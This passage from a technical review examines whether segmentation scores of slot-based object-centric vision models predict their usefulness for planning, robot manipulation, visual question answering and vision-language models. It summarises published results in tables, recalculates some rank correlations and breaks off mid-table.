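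When colours changed, the planner that used slots also had a modest advantage over one that used DINOv2's patch vectors without dividing them into objects. A third planner, whose encoder had no pretraining, did much worse. Pretrained features may therefore explain more of the robustness to colour changes than the masks do.

In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) compared an object-centric world model with DreamerV3, a leading world model that doesn't represent objects separately. The object-centric model reconstructed images about as well as DreamerV3 on a block-lifting task and somewhat better on a task with varied objects. Its predictions were about as accurate as DreamerV3's. But its agents struggled to grasp and lift the block after learning to reach it, and they earned less reward than DreamerV3's agents.

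Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments of contact and found that the vector for the block began to change as the arm came near, before anything had touched it. They suspect that this disturbed the policy. They report no segmentation scores, but a score averaged over whole episodes could easily hide such a problem, because contact lasts only a few frames.

### Robot manipulation

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test slots on robot arms, mostly with imitation learning, in which the policy copies demonstrations instead of learning from rewards. They usually find that slots help, but none of the four below ranks its encoders by segmentation score. These four can show when slots are useful, but they give only indirect evidence about whether better masks would make slots more useful.

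*Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025) compared SAVi, a version of Slot Attention for video, with two networks that produce a single vector. When pushing a cube, the policy using SAVi succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the policy using R3M, a network pretrained on first-person videos, 88 per cent. When the surrounding objects had new colours, success fell to 55 per cent with SAVi and 26 per cent with R3M. Only the policy using SAVi could pick up a cube and place it at the target, which it did 56 per cent of the time.

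The choice of encoder matters even when everything else stays the same. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2026) compares slots from SPOT with features from DINO, on which SPOT is built, using the same kind of policy. The policy succeeded at picking up and placing a cube 55.0 per cent of the time with slots, compared with 32.6 per cent with DINO's single vector and 31.7 per cent with a coarse grid of patches. Giving the policy the target's position in the image mattered just as much. Without it, the success rate with the same slots was only 31.0 per cent.

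Researchers often blame poor masks for failures without measuring mask quality. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea et al., 2025) reports that slot models did badly at placing a small object on a shelf, and suggests that the object was too small to segment. The slot model DINOSAUR had a success rate of 0.20, compared with 0.55 for the best encoder. But DINOv2, which supplies DINOSAUR's features, scored only 0.09 without slots. The weakness could have come from the features, in which case better masks might not have helped.

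Masks from a supervised model did not solve the problem either. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) combined DINOv2 features with masks from SAM, a segmentation model trained on annotated images, and the policies failed to learn. This result is weak evidence about mask quality, because the masks were unstable between frames and the researchers gave the policy each object's appearance but not its position. Without the position, a robot will have trouble picking up an object even if its mask is accurate.

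The same study comes closer to varying segmentation when it changes the number of slots. The researchers took a DINOSAUR model trained with 10 slots, ran it with 4 to 20, and trained a new policy each time. In scenes with unfamiliar distracting objects, the success rate was 0.34 with 4 slots and 0.60 with 20. In familiar scenes without distractors, going beyond 10 slots lowered the success rate from 0.76 to about 0.61.

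Chapin and colleagues explain the first result by suggesting that, with too few slots, a distractor merges into the same slot as the object the robot needs. They suggest that in simple scenes, extra slots split objects into parts, and the policy has trouble choosing among so many vectors. If they are right, the best number of slots depends on how cluttered the scene is. Scoring merging and splitting separately at each number of slots would help show how much of the loss in simple scenes came from the masks and how much from giving the policy more vectors to sort through.

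## Segmentation scores and answering questions about scenes

Segmentation scores poorly predict how well slots support answering questions about an image. In the main comparison of slot models on this task, a model with poor masks gave some of the best answers. Scores from a simple property probe correlated much better with answer quality. Slots have an advantage over patch vectors, but most of it disappears when a larger model answers the questions.

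### What a question requires

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used nine templates to generate questions about CLEVR, ClevrTex and Multi-dSprites scenes. A typical CLEVR question is how many small green objects are made of the same material as the purple cube. To answer it, a model has to find the purple cube, identify its material, pick out the small green objects, compare their materials with the cube's, and count the matches.

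Suppose a model must count the small green objects made of the same material as a purple cube. The scene contains a purple rubber cube, two small green rubber spheres and a small green metal cylinder, so the answer is two. If both spheres share a slot, the model may count only one. If the cube's slot represents it as metal, the model will count the cylinder instead and again answer one. A wrong count gets no credit, whereas a property probe would still get credit for everything else it predicted correctly in the scene.

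Other templates produce questions about whether a certain object exists, which of two groups is larger, whether two objects are the same size, or what shape is to the right of the green cube.

### Fifteen representations and 684 transformers

The study compares 15 representations. Six come from slot models: MONet, SPACE, Slot Attention, STEVE, DINOSAURv2 and ResNet Slot Attention, a version of Slot Attention with a deeper encoder. Six more come from pretrained networks, including DINOv2, that produce a grid of vectors. The other three come from a VAE and two kinds of CNN trained jointly with the question-answering model.

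A fixed language model turns the words of each question into vectors. A transformer takes these vectors and the slots or patches as input and assigns a probability to each possible answer. CLEVR has 24 possible answers: yes, no, the numbers up to six, and the values of the object properties. Only the transformer learns from the questions, except with the CNNs.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained 684 transformers with 2, 5 or 15 layers, which took about 13 GPU years. Besides the three synthetic datasets, they used two collections of questions about photographs, VQA-v2 and GQA. They scored each transformer by the percentage of questions it answered correctly. A transformer can score fairly well by guessing from the question alone, because some answers are more common than others. On Multi-dSprites, a transformer given no image scored 57 per cent.

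### High ARI and poor answers

These are the accuracies with 15 layers, in per cent. The researchers left MONet out on ClevrTex because it performed badly there.

| Representation | CLEVR | ClevrTex | Multi-dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| STEVE | 96.5 | 86.8 | 97.9 |
| ResNet Slot Attention | 96.2 | 67.6 | 91.6 |
| Slot Attention | 92.5 | 55.3 | 95.4 |
| SPACE | 96.8 | 54.2 | 90.0 |
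| MONet | 85.7 | – | 90.9 |
| DINOv2 patches | 98.9 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| VAE | 54.5 | 51.9 | 76.8 |

On ClevrTex, ResNet Slot Attention had the second-highest ARI of the five slot models, but the transformer using its slots answered only 67.6 per cent of questions correctly. STEVE segmented the scenes poorly and had the highest reconstruction error, yet its accuracy was the second best at 86.8 per cent, 19 points above that of ResNet Slot Attention.

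Segmentation scores predicted accuracy poorly on all three datasets, though slightly better on ClevrTex than on the other two. On ClevrTex, ARI, SC and mSC all correlated weakly with accuracy. On CLEVR, only ARI correlated with accuracy, and only slightly. On Multi-dSprites, none of the three scores did. The covering scores, SC and mSC, were particularly misleading for DINOSAURv2, which scored low on both across all three datasets even though it answered questions more accurately than any other slot model on ClevrTex.

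Reconstruction error was no better at predicting accuracy. On ClevrTex, the models with higher errors tended to answer more accurately. SPACE usually had the lowest reconstruction error of the slot models. It had the lowest accuracy on ClevrTex and Multi-dSprites, but the highest on CLEVR.

STEVE also provides some evidence from within a single design. One run had worse masks and reconstructions than the others but answered questions about as well. Mask and reconstruction scores also began to get worse after roughly 20,000 to 40,000 training steps, yet the model answered questions well after much longer training. Masks and usefulness therefore don't have to improve together during training, although they did in the planning study by Nazirjonov and colleagues, where later checkpoints of SlotContrast had better masks and made better plans. Knowing how accurately STEVE's earlier checkpoints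 answered questions would help show whether its slots became more informative as its masks got worse.

The type of question made little difference to the ranking of representations. On the synthetic datasets, the average rank correlation between accuracies on different types of question was at least 0.88, so the weak results for ARI probably don't come from one unusual type of question.

### Property prediction as a guide

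Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict object properties from each representation. The table shows the rank correlation between the probe's score on each property and overall accuracy on the questions. A dash means there is no result for that property.

| Property | CLEVR | ClevrTex | Multi-dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Shape | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
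| Material | 0.80 | 0.95 | – |
| Colour | 0.25 | – | 0.60 |
| Horizontal position | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Vertical position | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Most of these correlations are strong, and training a probe takes about a hundredth as long as training a transformer on the questions. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues therefore recommend using property prediction to choose a model.

Probing for material predicted accuracy on the ClevrTex questions better than probing for shape or size, even though none of the questions are about material. They cover only shape, size and relative position, because the names of the 60 materials would have been hard for the language model to process. A model that can represent a complicated surface may be better at representing ClevrTex objects in general. Probing several properties would be safer than relying on one.

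Comparing these correlations with those for ARI is not entirely fair, because ARI covers only the six slot models. A probe can be trained on any representation, including the VAE and the CNNs, which were among the worst at answering questions. Including such weak representations tends to raise a correlation, for the same reason that including failed models does. A fairer test would calculate both correlations on the slot models alone.

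### Why ARI predicted properties but not answers

Dittadi and colleagues found a strong correlation between ARI and property prediction, as did Papa and colleagues on textured objects. Several differences between those studies and this one could explain why ARI was a much weaker predictor here.

One is that the task is harder, since a question may involve every object in the scene. But if this were the whole explanation, ARI should still predict properties well among the newer models, and that is difficult to reconcile with the probe results. When one score has a rank correlation of a with a second, and the second has a correlation of b with a third, the correlation between the first and third on the same models can't be lower than

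$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If ARI correlated at 0.9 with property prediction, and property prediction correlated at 0.9 with accuracy on the questions, the correlation between ARI and accuracy would be at least 0.62. On Multi-dSprites, ARI and accuracy were uncorrelated. So among these slot models, either ARI no longer correlated strongly with property prediction, or property prediction was a weaker guide to accuracy than the table suggests. In the first case, the choice of models is a more likely cause than the difficulty of the questions.

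The models did change a lot. The four designs in Dittadi and colleagues' study all learned their slots by reconstructing pixels, but STEVE and DINOSAURv2 do not. DINOSAURv2 also uses a network pretrained on 142 million images. Slots from STEVE and DINOSAURv2 can therefore be more informative for reasons unrelated to their masks.

The models also differ in slot length. A slot has 256 numbers in DINOSAURv2, 192 in STEVE, 64 in both versions of Slot Attention and 38 in SPACE. On ClevrTex, the models with longer slots always had higher accuracy. Slot length can't fully explain accuracy, because SPACE did best on CLEVR with the shortest slots, but it is one of several differences that a segmentation score doesn't measure.

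STEVE's ARI may also understate how well it separates objects, because its masks come from the encoder's attention weights. STEVE has the same kind of transformer decoder as SLATE, so its slots may be particularly easy for another transformer to use, as Yoon and colleagues suggested for SLATE in reinforcement learning.

The study compared at most six slot models, so it could also have missed a moderate link. But even a moderate link wouldn't make ARI a good guide, because choosing by ARI would still have meant picking ResNet Slot Attention over STEVE on ClevrTex.

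The transformer that answers the questions is also much more powerful than a probe. A probe receives one slot at a time, so it can't combine the two halves of an object that a model has split. The transformer may be able to combine them because it receives all the slots, which could make some mask errors less harmful. It also brought five of the six slot models within about four points of each other on CLEVR, which left little variation for ARI to predict.

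But a large transformer can't make up for every weakness in a representation. On ClevrTex, accuracy with 15-layer transformers ranged from 54 to 94 per cent. On Multi-dSprites, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues gave the VAE a 20-layer transformer and Slot Attention a 2-layer one. The VAE did worse, even with eight times as many images and five times as many training steps. The researchers' comparison of ARI with accuracy uses only the 15-layer transformers, so ARI might have predicted accuracy better with smaller ones.

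The number of training questions also affects the ranking. On Multi-dSprites, ResNet Slot Attention ranked last of the six slot models when the transformer learned from questions about 40,000 images, and fourth when it learned from questions about 320,000. The slots and masks were the same both times, so no segmentation score could have predicted both positions.

The newer designs seem the most important of these explanations, because STEVE was the main outlier on all three datasets and the earlier studies had not included anything like it or DINOSAURv2. Testing this would require computing the correlation between ARI and property prediction across all six slot models, then again without STEVE and DINOSAURv2.

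Better segmentation sometimes comes with better answers. *Predicting Video Slot Attention Queries from Random Slot-Feature Pairs* (2025) introduces a slot model for video that beat SlotContrast at finding and recognising objects, and at answering questions about synthetic videos. The gain on questions was relatively small, which the paper attributes to simple videos on which SlotContrast already did well. Because the comparison covers only two models, and the new one improved both masks and recognition, it can't show that better masks led to the better answers.

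### Slots, patches and the size of the transformer

On ClevrTex, Multi-dSprites and GQA, DINOSAURv2's slots lost most of their advantage over DINOv2's patches when the transformer grew from two layers to five. With 15 layers, the slots and patches scored within 0.2 points of each other on all three datasets.

Slots are useful partly because they make information easier to access. They also take less compute to process, because DINOv2 produces 256 vectors for each image and DINOSAURv2 had at most 11 slots.

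On VQA-v2, the slots scored 61.3 per cent and the patches 58.4 per cent with a 2-layer transformer. Larger transformers overfitted the smaller set of questions, so the researchers report only the 2-layer results. We can't tell whether the patches would have caught up given more data.

CLEVR was the exception. With 15 layers, DINOSAURv2's accuracy was 94.3 per cent and DINOv2's was 98.9. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that DINOSAURv2 was very sensitive to its training settings on CLEVR, and think this probably explains the result. The slots did particularly badly on questions about an object's colour, with an accuracy of 63.0 per cent compared with 99.7 for the patches. For shape, material and size, the slots were less than three points behind.

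So the patches contained the colours, but the slots had lost them or stored them in a form that even a 15-layer transformer couldn't use well. A segmentation score doesn't measure this kind of loss. DINOSAURv2 learns to reconstruct features instead of pixels, which may make storing exact colours less necessary. Slot Attention, which reconstructs pixels, reached 93.5 per cent on the same questions.

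*Lost in the Slots* criticises the study for training small transformers from scratch on the same dataset it uses for testing, and for having them choose from a fixed list of answers. High accuracy under these conditions doesn't show that a model can handle unfamiliar scenes.

### Questions about unfamiliar combinations

Two later papers also use a fixed list of answers but test objects that never appeared in training. The first, *Object-Centric Representations Generalize Better Compositionally with Less Compute* (Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues, 2025), used scenes in the style of ClevrTex. DINOSAURv2 gave better answers than DINOv2 about new combinations of properties, and its answering model used about four to eight times less computation.

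The second paper, *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026), adds scenes of vehicles in the style of the Super-CLEVR dataset and of household objects in the style of MOVi-C. In the ClevrTex scenes, eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials make 192 possible objects. The researchers reserved a fifth of these for testing. The training scenes drew on 80 per cent of the possible objects in the easy setting, 40 per cent in the medium setting and 20 per cent in the hard one. For example, the transformer might see small leather cubes and large leather teapots in training, then have to answer questions about a small leather teapot.

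These proportions were too easy on Super-CLEVR because it has so many combinations, so the researchers used 10, 5 and 1 per cent for that dataset. Every training set had 40,000 images and about 1.7 million questions.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the unfamiliar objects. In the last column, a 5-layer transformer received a list of the objects' true properties instead of an image.

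| Scenes | Setting | DINOv2, 2 layers | DINOSAURv2, 2 layers | DINOv2, 5 layers | DINOSAURv2, 5 layers | True properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClevrTex | Easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 99.2 |
| ClevrTex | Medium | 58.8 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 73.3 | 97.5 |
| ClevrTex | Hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 76.2 |
| Super-CLEVR | Easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 | 93.3 |
| Super-CLEVR | Medium | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 91.6 |
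| Super-CLEVR | Hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| MOVi-C | Easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 96.3 |
| MOVi-C | Medium | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 84.2 |
| MOVi-C | Hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 78.8 |

With a two-layer transformer, slots did better than patches in eight of the nine settings, by up to 12 points. With five layers, patches did better in the easy settings and the two were almost equal in the hard ones, where slots led by at most 0.4 points. The two-layer results are therefore the main support for Kapl and colleagues' conclusion that slots are superior for harder generalisation. They also compared SigLIP2, a network trained on images and text, with slots built from its features. With five layers, the slots scored between 0.8 points lower and 0.9 points higher in the hard settings.

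The last column shows the upper limit on what better masks could achieve with this transformer. Even with a perfect description of every object, the transformer answered only 67 to 79 per cent of questions correctly in the hard settings. The remaining errors come from its failure to generalise to new combinations, and better segmentation would not remove them. DINOv2 and DINOSAURv2 both scored far below these limits, so better representations could still raise accuracy considerably.

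Slots also needed fewer training images. In the easy MOVi-C setting, the 2-layer transformer did better with slots than with patches at every training set size from 1,024 images to 40,000. With the 5-layer transformer, patches caught up only when it was trained on all 40,000 images.

DINOSAURv2 saves computation, but the savings are easy to overstate. In the easy Super-CLEVR setting, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times as much computation to match DINOSAURv2's best result, and with three times as much, it scored 3.5 points higher. These figures count only the answering model's computation. DINOSAURv2 first needed 300,000 training steps on each version of each dataset, so the savings are greatest when the same slots can be used for many tasks.

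### Fewer vectors or better ones

DINOSAURv2 might have done well with the small transformer only because it has 7 vectors instead of 256. Kapl and colleagues tested this by reducing DINOv2's patches to 7 vectors in two other ways. One used an attention layer trained with the transformer, and the other used k-means, a standard clustering method that groups similar patches and averages each group. In the medium ClevrTex setting with a two-layer transformer, accuracy was 71.2 per cent with slots, 54.1 with the attention layer and 49.8 with k-means.

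The small number of vectors therefore can't explain the slots' advantage. But DINOSAURv2, unlike the other two methods, had trained on images from the dataset before seeing any questions. Some of its advantage may come from this extra training rather than from dividing the scene into objects.

Kapl and colleagues compare slots with patches, not good masks with bad ones. The closest they come to varying the segmentation is in changing the number of slots. The ClevrTex-style scenes contain three to six objects, so a model with five slots often has to put two objects together or merge one with the background. These are the accuracies on unfamiliar objects:

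| Slots | Easy, 2 layers | Medium, 2 layers | Hard, 2 layers | Easy, 5 layers | Medium, 5 layers | Hard, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.2 | 63.6 | 51.2 | 71.9 | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| 7 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| 9 | 80.0 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 83.6 | 74.1 | 56.0 |
| 11 | 79.7 | 73.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 74.3 | 56.8 |

Using too few slots clearly hurt question answering. Using more slots than the scene needs usually helped a little, even though a model with spare slots is likely to split some objects or the background. With 11 slots and five layers, DINOSAURv2 matched DINOv2 in the easy setting, with 85.7 per cent against 85.4.

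This fits the idea that a transformer can combine the parts of a split object but has more trouble when two objects share a slot. If the extra slots did split objects, they would have lowered ARI while accuracy rose. However, 11 slots hold more numbers than seven slots do, so the improvement may have come from the extra capacity. Measuring ARI at each number of slots, and shortening the slots to keep their total length the same, would help to separate the two effects.

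## Slots from photographs as input to language models

When a pretrained language model uses slots to answer questions about photographs, slots from the model with the best masks lead to some of the worst answers. But the finished models being compared differ in many ways besides their masks. When researchers changed the masks but filled the vectors with the same kind of features, better masks improved the answers.

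### Seven slots in place of an image

The question-answering studies above mostly trained a separate small transformer for each dataset. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) instead gave the slots to a large language model. It followed LLaVA, a standard recipe for vision-language models, in which the language model receives an image as a series of vectors called visual tokens. DINOv2 supplies 196 of these tokens per image, one for each patch, and a slot model supplies seven.

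Training has two stages. First, a small network called the connector learns to translate slots into vectors that the language model can use. Then the connector and the language model learn together from questions and instructions about images. Singh and colleagues ran every test without further training. They compared eight slot models, pairing each with Phi-2, which has about 3 billion parameters, and with Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion.

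Singh and colleagues also tested a blind model, which receives random noise in place of the visual tokens, to measure how many questions a language model can get right from the wording alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent with Phi-2. StableLSD is a version of LSD with a DINOv2 encoder and a pretrained diffusion decoder, and mFRESA is their extension of it.

| Visual input | SugarCrepe | NaturalBench | OOD-CV | Counterfactual numbers |
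|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (blind) | 49.4 | 0.4 | 51.0 | 28.0 |
| DINOv2 patches | 82.1 | 8.4 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 76.0 | 3.4 | 53.9 | 34.5 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 70.9 | 2.9 | 55.2 | 39.1 |
| StableLSD | 72.9 | 3.0 | 52.9 | 38.3 |
| mFRESA | 77.3 | 4.2 | 55.6 | 38.1 |

In SugarCrepe, the model chooses between a true caption and a false one that differs in a detail. NaturalBench pairs images and questions so that the right answer changes with the image. OOD-CV uses images with unusual textures and backgrounds. The last column covers questions such as how many dogs there would be if two more were added.

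Slots did well considering how few there were. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in an image, six slot models scored between 79.7 and 82.2 per cent with Phi-2, and DINOv2 scored 82.1 per cent. But on NaturalBench, which tests whether a model can recognise objects and match them with the right attributes and relations, the best slot model scored half as high as DINOv2.

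Singh and colleagues describe most of the slot models as competitive with DINOv2 on OOD-CV, which seems generous for the results with Phi-2. DINOSAURv2 scored four points below DINOv2, and the blind model scored only seven points below DINOv2. DINOSAURv2 therefore achieved 42 per cent of DINOv2's gain over the blind model, compared with 81 per cent on SugarCrepe. With Qwen2-7B, its share on OOD-CV was 77 per cent.

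Dey and colleagues used the same training recipe with other language models and found slots less useful. With the language model Vicuna-7B, DINOv2's patches scored 63.1 per cent on GQA, and the three slot models built on DINOv2 scored between 56.5 and 56.8. When they enlarged the language model Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, DINOv2's lead over DINOSAURv2 on GQA grew from 4.5 points to 7.4. Patches had also gained more than slots from larger transformers in the earlier studies.

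### One model behind the negative correlation

Singh and colleagues conclude that segmentation scores are weak proxies for usefulness. Their main example compares four models built on DINOv2. The table gives each model's mIoU on COCO and its accuracy on the VQAv2 questions with Phi-2.

| Model | mIoU | Rank | VQAv2 accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 34.52 | 1 | 60.97 | 4 |
| mFRESA | 30.60 | 2 | 65.75 | 1 |
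| DINOSAURv2 | 27.25 | 3 | 63.84 | 2 |
| StableLSD | 24.52 | 4 | 62.06 | 3 |

The rank differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so their squares add up to 12. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{4 \times 15} = -0.2$$

which is the value that Singh and colleagues report. Without FT-DINOSAUR, however, the other three models have the same order on both scores, and the correlation is +1. The same thing happens with accuracy on SugarCrepe or NaturalBench, and with mBO in place of mIoU.

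The negative correlation therefore depends entirely on one model. The perfect correlation among the other three isn't strong evidence either, since three models can easily fall in the same order by chance.

FT-DINOSAUR's low rank also depends on the test and the language model. On SugarCrepe, it scored five points below DINOSAURv2 with Phi-2 but three points above it with Qwen2-7B. Singh and colleagues break down the GQA results for six slot models. Of these, FT-DINOSAUR scored highest on questions about whether an object exists, with 80.0 per cent, but two points below DINOSAURv2 on questions about an object's category.

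FT-DINOSAUR's masks may be more of an advantage when the task is to locate something. Dey and colleagues used RefCOCO, in which the model has to find the part of a photograph that a phrase describes. With Vicuna-7B, FT-DINOSAUR scored 45.1 on the main set of phrases and DINOSAURv2 scored 35.5. But DINOv2's patches scored 67.4 without any explicit masks.

### Recalculating the correlation for eight models

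Singh and colleagues also compare all eight slot models on a set of 10,000 GQA questions for which they know which objects matter. These are the mIoU scores and the accuracies with each language model:

| Model | mIoU | Accuracy, Phi-2 | Accuracy, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 59.09 | 61.05 | 65.21 |
| mFRESA | 56.92 | 67.58 | 71.41 |
| SlotDiffusion | 54.91 | 61.54 | 65.75 |
| SPOT | 53.76 | 64.08 | 68.32 |
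| DINOSAUR | 50.52 | 60.13 | 64.05 |
| VQDINO | 48.50 | 65.55 | 68.18 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 47.99 | 66.27 | 68.54 |
| StableLSD | 47.94 | 64.64 | 69.02 |

The February 2026 version of the paper gives the rank correlations between mIoU and accuracy as 0.35 with Phi-2 and 0.50 with Qwen2-7B. Its own scores do not produce these numbers. The squared rank differences add up to 106 and 108, so the correlations are

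$$1 - \frac{6 \times 106}{8 \times 63} \approx -0.26 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{6 \times 108}{8 \times 63} \approx -0.29$$

Either the stated correlations or some of the printed scores must be wrong. The paper's project page repeats the conclusion about weak proxies but gives no correlations.

The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, because none of the four values is reliably different from zero. With eight models, a rank correlation needs an absolute value of at least about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

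Removing FT-DINOSAUR has a smaller effect here than in the comparison of four models. The correlations among the remaining seven are -0.04 and -0.07, so mIoU would not have helped to choose among them. But with so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction could easily go undetected.

The experiment's design may also hide a link between segmentation quality and usefulness. To keep the relevant objects prominent, Singh and colleagues left out images where those objects covered less than a tenth of the picture. Small objects are often the hardest to segment, so the test may exclude many of the questions for which good masks would help most.

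Variation between training runs also adds some noise. Training the language model takes about a day on eight large GPUs, and Singh and colleagues considered repeated runs infeasible. They generated answers five times with different random seeds and found little variation, but this doesn't show how much the scores would change if they retrained the system.

### Fine-tuning as an explanation

Singh and colleagues suggest that FT-DINOSAUR answers badly because its encoder is fine-tuned. The other three models in the smaller comparison leave DINOv2 unchanged, while FT-DINOSAUR trains it further on COCO, a much smaller dataset than DINOv2 was originally trained on. This could make the encoder better at separating objects but erase some of its general knowledge.

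This is plausible given how fine-tuning changes the features. Didolkar and colleagues fine-tune one copy of DINOv2 as the encoder and keep a second copy frozen to provide the features that the slots have to reconstruct. DINOv2's original features are similar for the heads of different people. After fine-tuning, the features of one person's parts are more similar to each other, and different people are easier to tell apart.

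Didolkar and colleagues confirmed this by clustering the features in each COCO image, which gave an FG-ARI of 27.4 with the original features and 34.0 with the fine-tuned ones. An encoder that emphasises the differences between two people may represent less clearly that both are people. But this loss isn't inevitable, because the slots still have to reconstruct the original features, which contain information about categories.

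Didolkar and colleagues say that fine-tuning "does not hurt generalization", but they base this on the quality of the segmentation masks. On most of the unfamiliar datasets, a model fine-tuned on COCO segmented objects about as well as, or better than, one fine-tuned on the dataset itself. Fine-tuning could still have made the contents of the slots worse.

Fine-tuning explains little of the improvement in the masks as measured by IoU-based scores. In a smaller version of the model, it raised FG-ARI on COCO from 42.5 to 46.5 but mBO only from 28.8 to 29.8. Most of the later gain in mBO came from training on larger images, which raised it from 32.0 to 35.6. Fine-tuning could therefore be the main reason for FT-DINOSAUR's worse answers without being the main reason for its high mIoU.

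Testing the language model with slots from each stage of FT-DINOSAUR's development would help settle this. If accuracy dropped when fine-tuning began and stayed the same when the images became larger, that would support Singh and colleagues' explanation and show that sharper masks don't reduce accuracy.

### Changing the masks and keeping the features

Dey and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the masks. They kept the masks from DINOSAURv2 and FT-DINOSAUR but replaced each slot with the average of the frozen DINOv2's patch vectors inside its mask, as in their property probes. They trained the vision-language model on these averages as they had on the slots. With either model's masks, it received seven vectors of the same length, made from the same features, so only the masks differed.

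The next table shows the results with Vicuna-7B. MME covers a wide range of perception and reasoning tasks, and CV-Bench covers counting, spatial relations, depth and distance.

| Masks | Contents of the vectors | MME | POPE | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2 | Its own slots | 1510 | 82.6 | 56.5 |
| DINOSAURv2 | Averaged DINOv2 features | 1537 | 82.4 | 56.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Its own slots | 1436 | 82.3 | 55.5 |
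| FT-DINOSAUR | Averaged DINOv2 features | 1614 | 83.0 | 58.5 |
| None | All DINOv2 patches | 1661 | 86.8 | 59.2 |

With averaged features as input, FT-DINOSAUR's better masks raised the MME score by 78 points, CV-Bench by 2.4 and POPE by only 0.6. This is some of the best evidence that better masks can cause better answers. A correlation across finished models would have missed it, because FT-DINOSAUR did worse on all three tests when each model used its own slots.

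The contents of the vectors mattered more than the masks. Replacing FT-DINOSAUR's slots with averaged features, while keeping its masks, raised MME by 178 points and CV-Bench by 3.0. This fits the idea that fine-tuning damaged the contents, but the slots were also shorter, with 256 numbers each compared with 768 for the averages. Averaging the fine-tuned encoder's features inside the same masks would separate the loss caused by the encoder from the loss caused by turning its features into slots.

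A property probe would not have predicted the benefit of better masks. With averaged features, category accuracy was slightly lower for FT-DINOSAUR's masks than for DINOSAURv2's, and position prediction hardly changed. Property probes, which predicted accuracy well on synthetic scenes, may therefore miss something that matters in photographs. But Dey and colleagues compared only two sets of masks, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

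Using more vectors didn't close the remaining gap. Dey and colleagues ran FT-DINOSAUR with 64 and 144 slots, enough for the relevant objects and the background. With averaged features, it scored 84.3 and 84.1 on POPE, respectively, compared with 86.8 for all the patches. Its own slots scored slightly lower than the averaged features at both slot counts.

### Adding targets to reconstruct

A change to the training of a slot model can also improve both its masks and its answers. StableLSD learns by reconstructing the image. Singh and colleagues added two more decoders to make mFRESA, so that the same slots also have to reconstruct DINOv2's features and a map of the edges in the image. Training reduces the sum of the three errors:

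$$\mathcal{L} = L_2(I, \hat{I}) + L_2(F, \hat{F}) + L_2(H, \hat{H})$$

where I is the image, F its DINOv2 features and H the edge map, the hats mark the reconstructions, and $L_2$ measures squared error. The encoder stays frozen. The table shows the effect of adding each target, with Phi-2 as the language model.

| Reconstruction targets | mIoU | GQA | VQAv2 | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 47.9 | 51.5 | 62.1 | 72.9 |
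| Image and features | 55.8 | 52.2 | 61.4 | 75.9 |
| Image, features and edges | 56.9 | 53.9 | 65.6 | 77.3 |

Adding both targets raised every score, but mask quality and answer accuracy improved most at different steps. Adding features raised mIoU by almost eight points, while VQAv2 accuracy fell slightly. Adding edges raised mIoU by only about one point and VQAv2 accuracy by more than four.

The answers seem to have improved because reconstructing several things forced the slots to keep more information, some of which helped separate the objects and some of which helped answer questions. If the masks were the main reason, the first step should have helped more with VQAv2. The extra decoders also nearly doubled training time, from 43 to 82 hours on one GPU.

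### Right answers from the wrong slot

Singh and colleagues argue that scoring masks and answers separately misses two kinds of failure. In localisation fragmentation, the model answers correctly but its masks match the relevant objects poorly. In representation fragmentation, the masks may be good, but the information behind the answer is spread over several slots or comes from the wrong one.

Grounded accuracy (G-Acc) addresses the first problem by giving credit for a correct answer only to the extent that the masks match the objects in the question. Attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA) also checks which slots the answer depended on. In simplified form, for N questions,

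$$\text{G-Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} c_q\, m_q, \qquad \text{AwGA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} c_q\, a_q$$

Here $c_q$ is 1 if the answer to question q is correct and 0 otherwise, and $m_q$ is the overlap between the model's masks and the true masks of the relevant objects. To calculate $a_q$, the researchers measure how much a small change in each slot would affect the answer. They then combine the masks of the K most influential slots and measure how well the combined mask overlaps with the relevant objects.

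Suppose the question is what colour an umbrella is, and the umbrella covers 20 patches. One slot's mask covers 18 of them and nothing else, for an IoU of 0.90. A second slot covers the other two patches and the 38 patches of the person holding the umbrella, so its IoU with the umbrella is 2/58, or 0.03. With K set to 1, the scores for this question are:

| What the model does | Accuracy | G-Acc | AwGA |
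|---|---|---|---|
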